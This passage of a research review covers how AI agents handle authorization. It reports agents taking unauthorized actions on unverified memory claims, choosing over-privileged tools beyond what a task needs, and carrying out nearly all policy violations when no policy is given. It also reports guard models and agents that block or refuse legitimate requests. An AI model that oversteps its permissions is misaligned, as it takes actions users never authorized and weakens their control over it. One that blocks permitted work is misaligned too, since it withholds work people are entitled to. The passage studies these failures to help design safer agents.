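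The team then gave seven models a note containing the claim and varied what else the note recorded. The label in the table tells the model whether the claim has the user's authority:

| Contents of the note | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
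| Claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim, source in words and label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the model gets the same text in both cases, so it couldn't tell them apart even if it understood authorization perfectly. The warning reduced authorized and unauthorized actions equally, so it made the models more cautious but no better at distinguishing the cases. Correct labels nearly eliminated the unauthorized actions without reducing the authorized ones. Missing information therefore caused most of the failures in the first row.

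Naming the source in words helped much less than adding a label. The models still took 40.5% of the unauthorized actions, perhaps because knowing where a claim came from doesn't settle what that source is allowed to authorize. A label comes close to stating the decision, so the results show that most of these models can respect a judgment about authority, but not that they can make one themselves.

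Even with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorized actions, compared with at most 1.7% for each of the other six models. It often didn't use the information it had, so better records alone wouldn't fix its errors.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system that wrote its own notes and predicted the labels. The labels reduced unauthorized actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, while completed authorized actions went from 139 to 140. But the 350 cases come from only 50 original conversations, so up to about 6% of similar conversations could still lead to an unauthorized action.

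Information about tools has a weaker effect. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tools with limited powers and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. Six of eleven models used a more powerful tool unnecessarily in over 30% of the 544 scenarios. Temporary errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but in 35 others it switched to one after trying two of the limited tools.

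*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran these scenarios with each tool's privilege level in its description. Unnecessary use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect. For most models, however, the information mainly delayed the move to a powerful tool until the limited ones had failed, rather than preventing it.

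### Agents and checkers trained on rules

The benchmarks so far test general models whose developers don't disclose what permission training they gave them. The results show how well these models respect authority in new situations, but not what a particular fine-tuning run taught them. Measuring that requires testing the same model before and after the run.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a guard, a separate model that checks each tool call before it takes effect. The second model in Klisura and colleagues' two-step design has a similar role. The guard receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, a description of the tool and any state visible before the call. The policies come from ten families, such as limits on amounts, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. Every violation in the test uses a tool that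 the policy permits, so the guard has to check details such as whether a transfer exceeds $500.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B in ten rounds on newly generated requests. They then tested it on groups of scenarios absent from training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violating episodes let through | 17.11% | 7.89% |
| Legitimate episodes blocked | 1.97% | 5.92% |
| Violating calls flagged or blocked | 95.88% | 97.65% |

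The first row should be read alongside the last. The guard can respond to a suspicious call by asking for verification instead of blocking it, and before training it already did one or the other for nearly all violations. Training mostly taught it to block calls for which it had previously only asked for verification. Training also improved detection slightly. When the team counted every verification request as a block, the trained guard still made fewer errors of both kinds than the untrained one.

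The test scenarios were new, but the ten policy families and their templates were the same as in training. Shang and colleagues state that the results therefore don't establish generalization to new types of policy.

Their tests on outside data suggest that the trained guard is more likely to block calls in general. On VIOLA, a benchmark of several agents working together, it let through fewer violations than before training but blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 legitimate runs, up from 11. In a trial with simulated tools, the number of violations let through fell from 18 of 90 to two, while the number of legitimate calls blocked rose by about 12 of 90.

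When Claude Sonnet 5, a general model, acted as the agent without a policy, it carried out 99.34% of the violations in the new scenarios. Putting the policy in its prompt reduced this to 13.16%, though the model also refused 9.21% of legitimate requests. The trained guard did better on both measures, but the written policy made by far the largest difference.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, trained the agent itself. Their rules concern procedure, such as which tool to call first and how often, so this is indirect evidence about permissions. They used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 examples built from 15 patterns of tool use. The main part of the reward was a compliance score:

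*C* = 1 − (weight of the rules broken) / (weight of all the rules)

| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns, new values | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Two patterns kept out of training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |

The gains on new patterns and names are encouraging, because a model that had memorized fixed tool sequences should have failed on them. But the last two tests have only 39 tasks each, and the study trained a single small model. The reward also covered correct answers, so some of the improvement may come from the model getting better at the tasks in general. The compliance score of 0.803 is an average that gives partial credit, so an agent that follows nine rules but breaks a tenth, against deleting records,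 would still score well if the rules had equal weights.

Other experiments have trained models on permissions for tools. Yang and colleagues trained agents to prefer the least powerful tool that suffices, which substantially reduced unnecessary use of more powerful tools. Li and colleagues included phone commands among the tasks for their models that write out an access check. They labeled each tool by the kind of object it affects and by whether it reads or writes. None of these experiments trained an acting agent under some access policies and then tested it on policies with types of rules that were absent from its training.

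### A test for the clinic's agent

The clinic could run that experiment by varying Dr Lind's request and the written policy separately. The correct behaviour depends on both:

| Request | Policy lets clinicians delete duplicates | Policy forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| "List the duplicate records" | List only | List only |
| "List the duplicate records, then delete them" | List and delete | List, but don't delete |

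The four conditions vary whether the policy allows deletion and whether the agent is told to delete. An agent that deletes whenever the policy allows it fails when it has not been told to delete. One that follows every instruction fails when it is told to delete but the policy forbids it, and one that never deletes fails when deletion is both requested and allowed. The clinic should leave the delete tool working in all four conditions and record every call until the agent stops.

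To measure the effect of training, the clinic would run the test before and after fine-tuning, with the same harness and with tools and types of rule that training did not include. It could also add a note to the agent's memory saying that someone has approved the deletions. In half the runs, the note would name the practice manager, who can approve deletions under the policy, and in the other half a software supplier, who can't. If the trained agent deletes less often in every condition, even when deletion is correct, it has become more cautious but no better at applying the policy.
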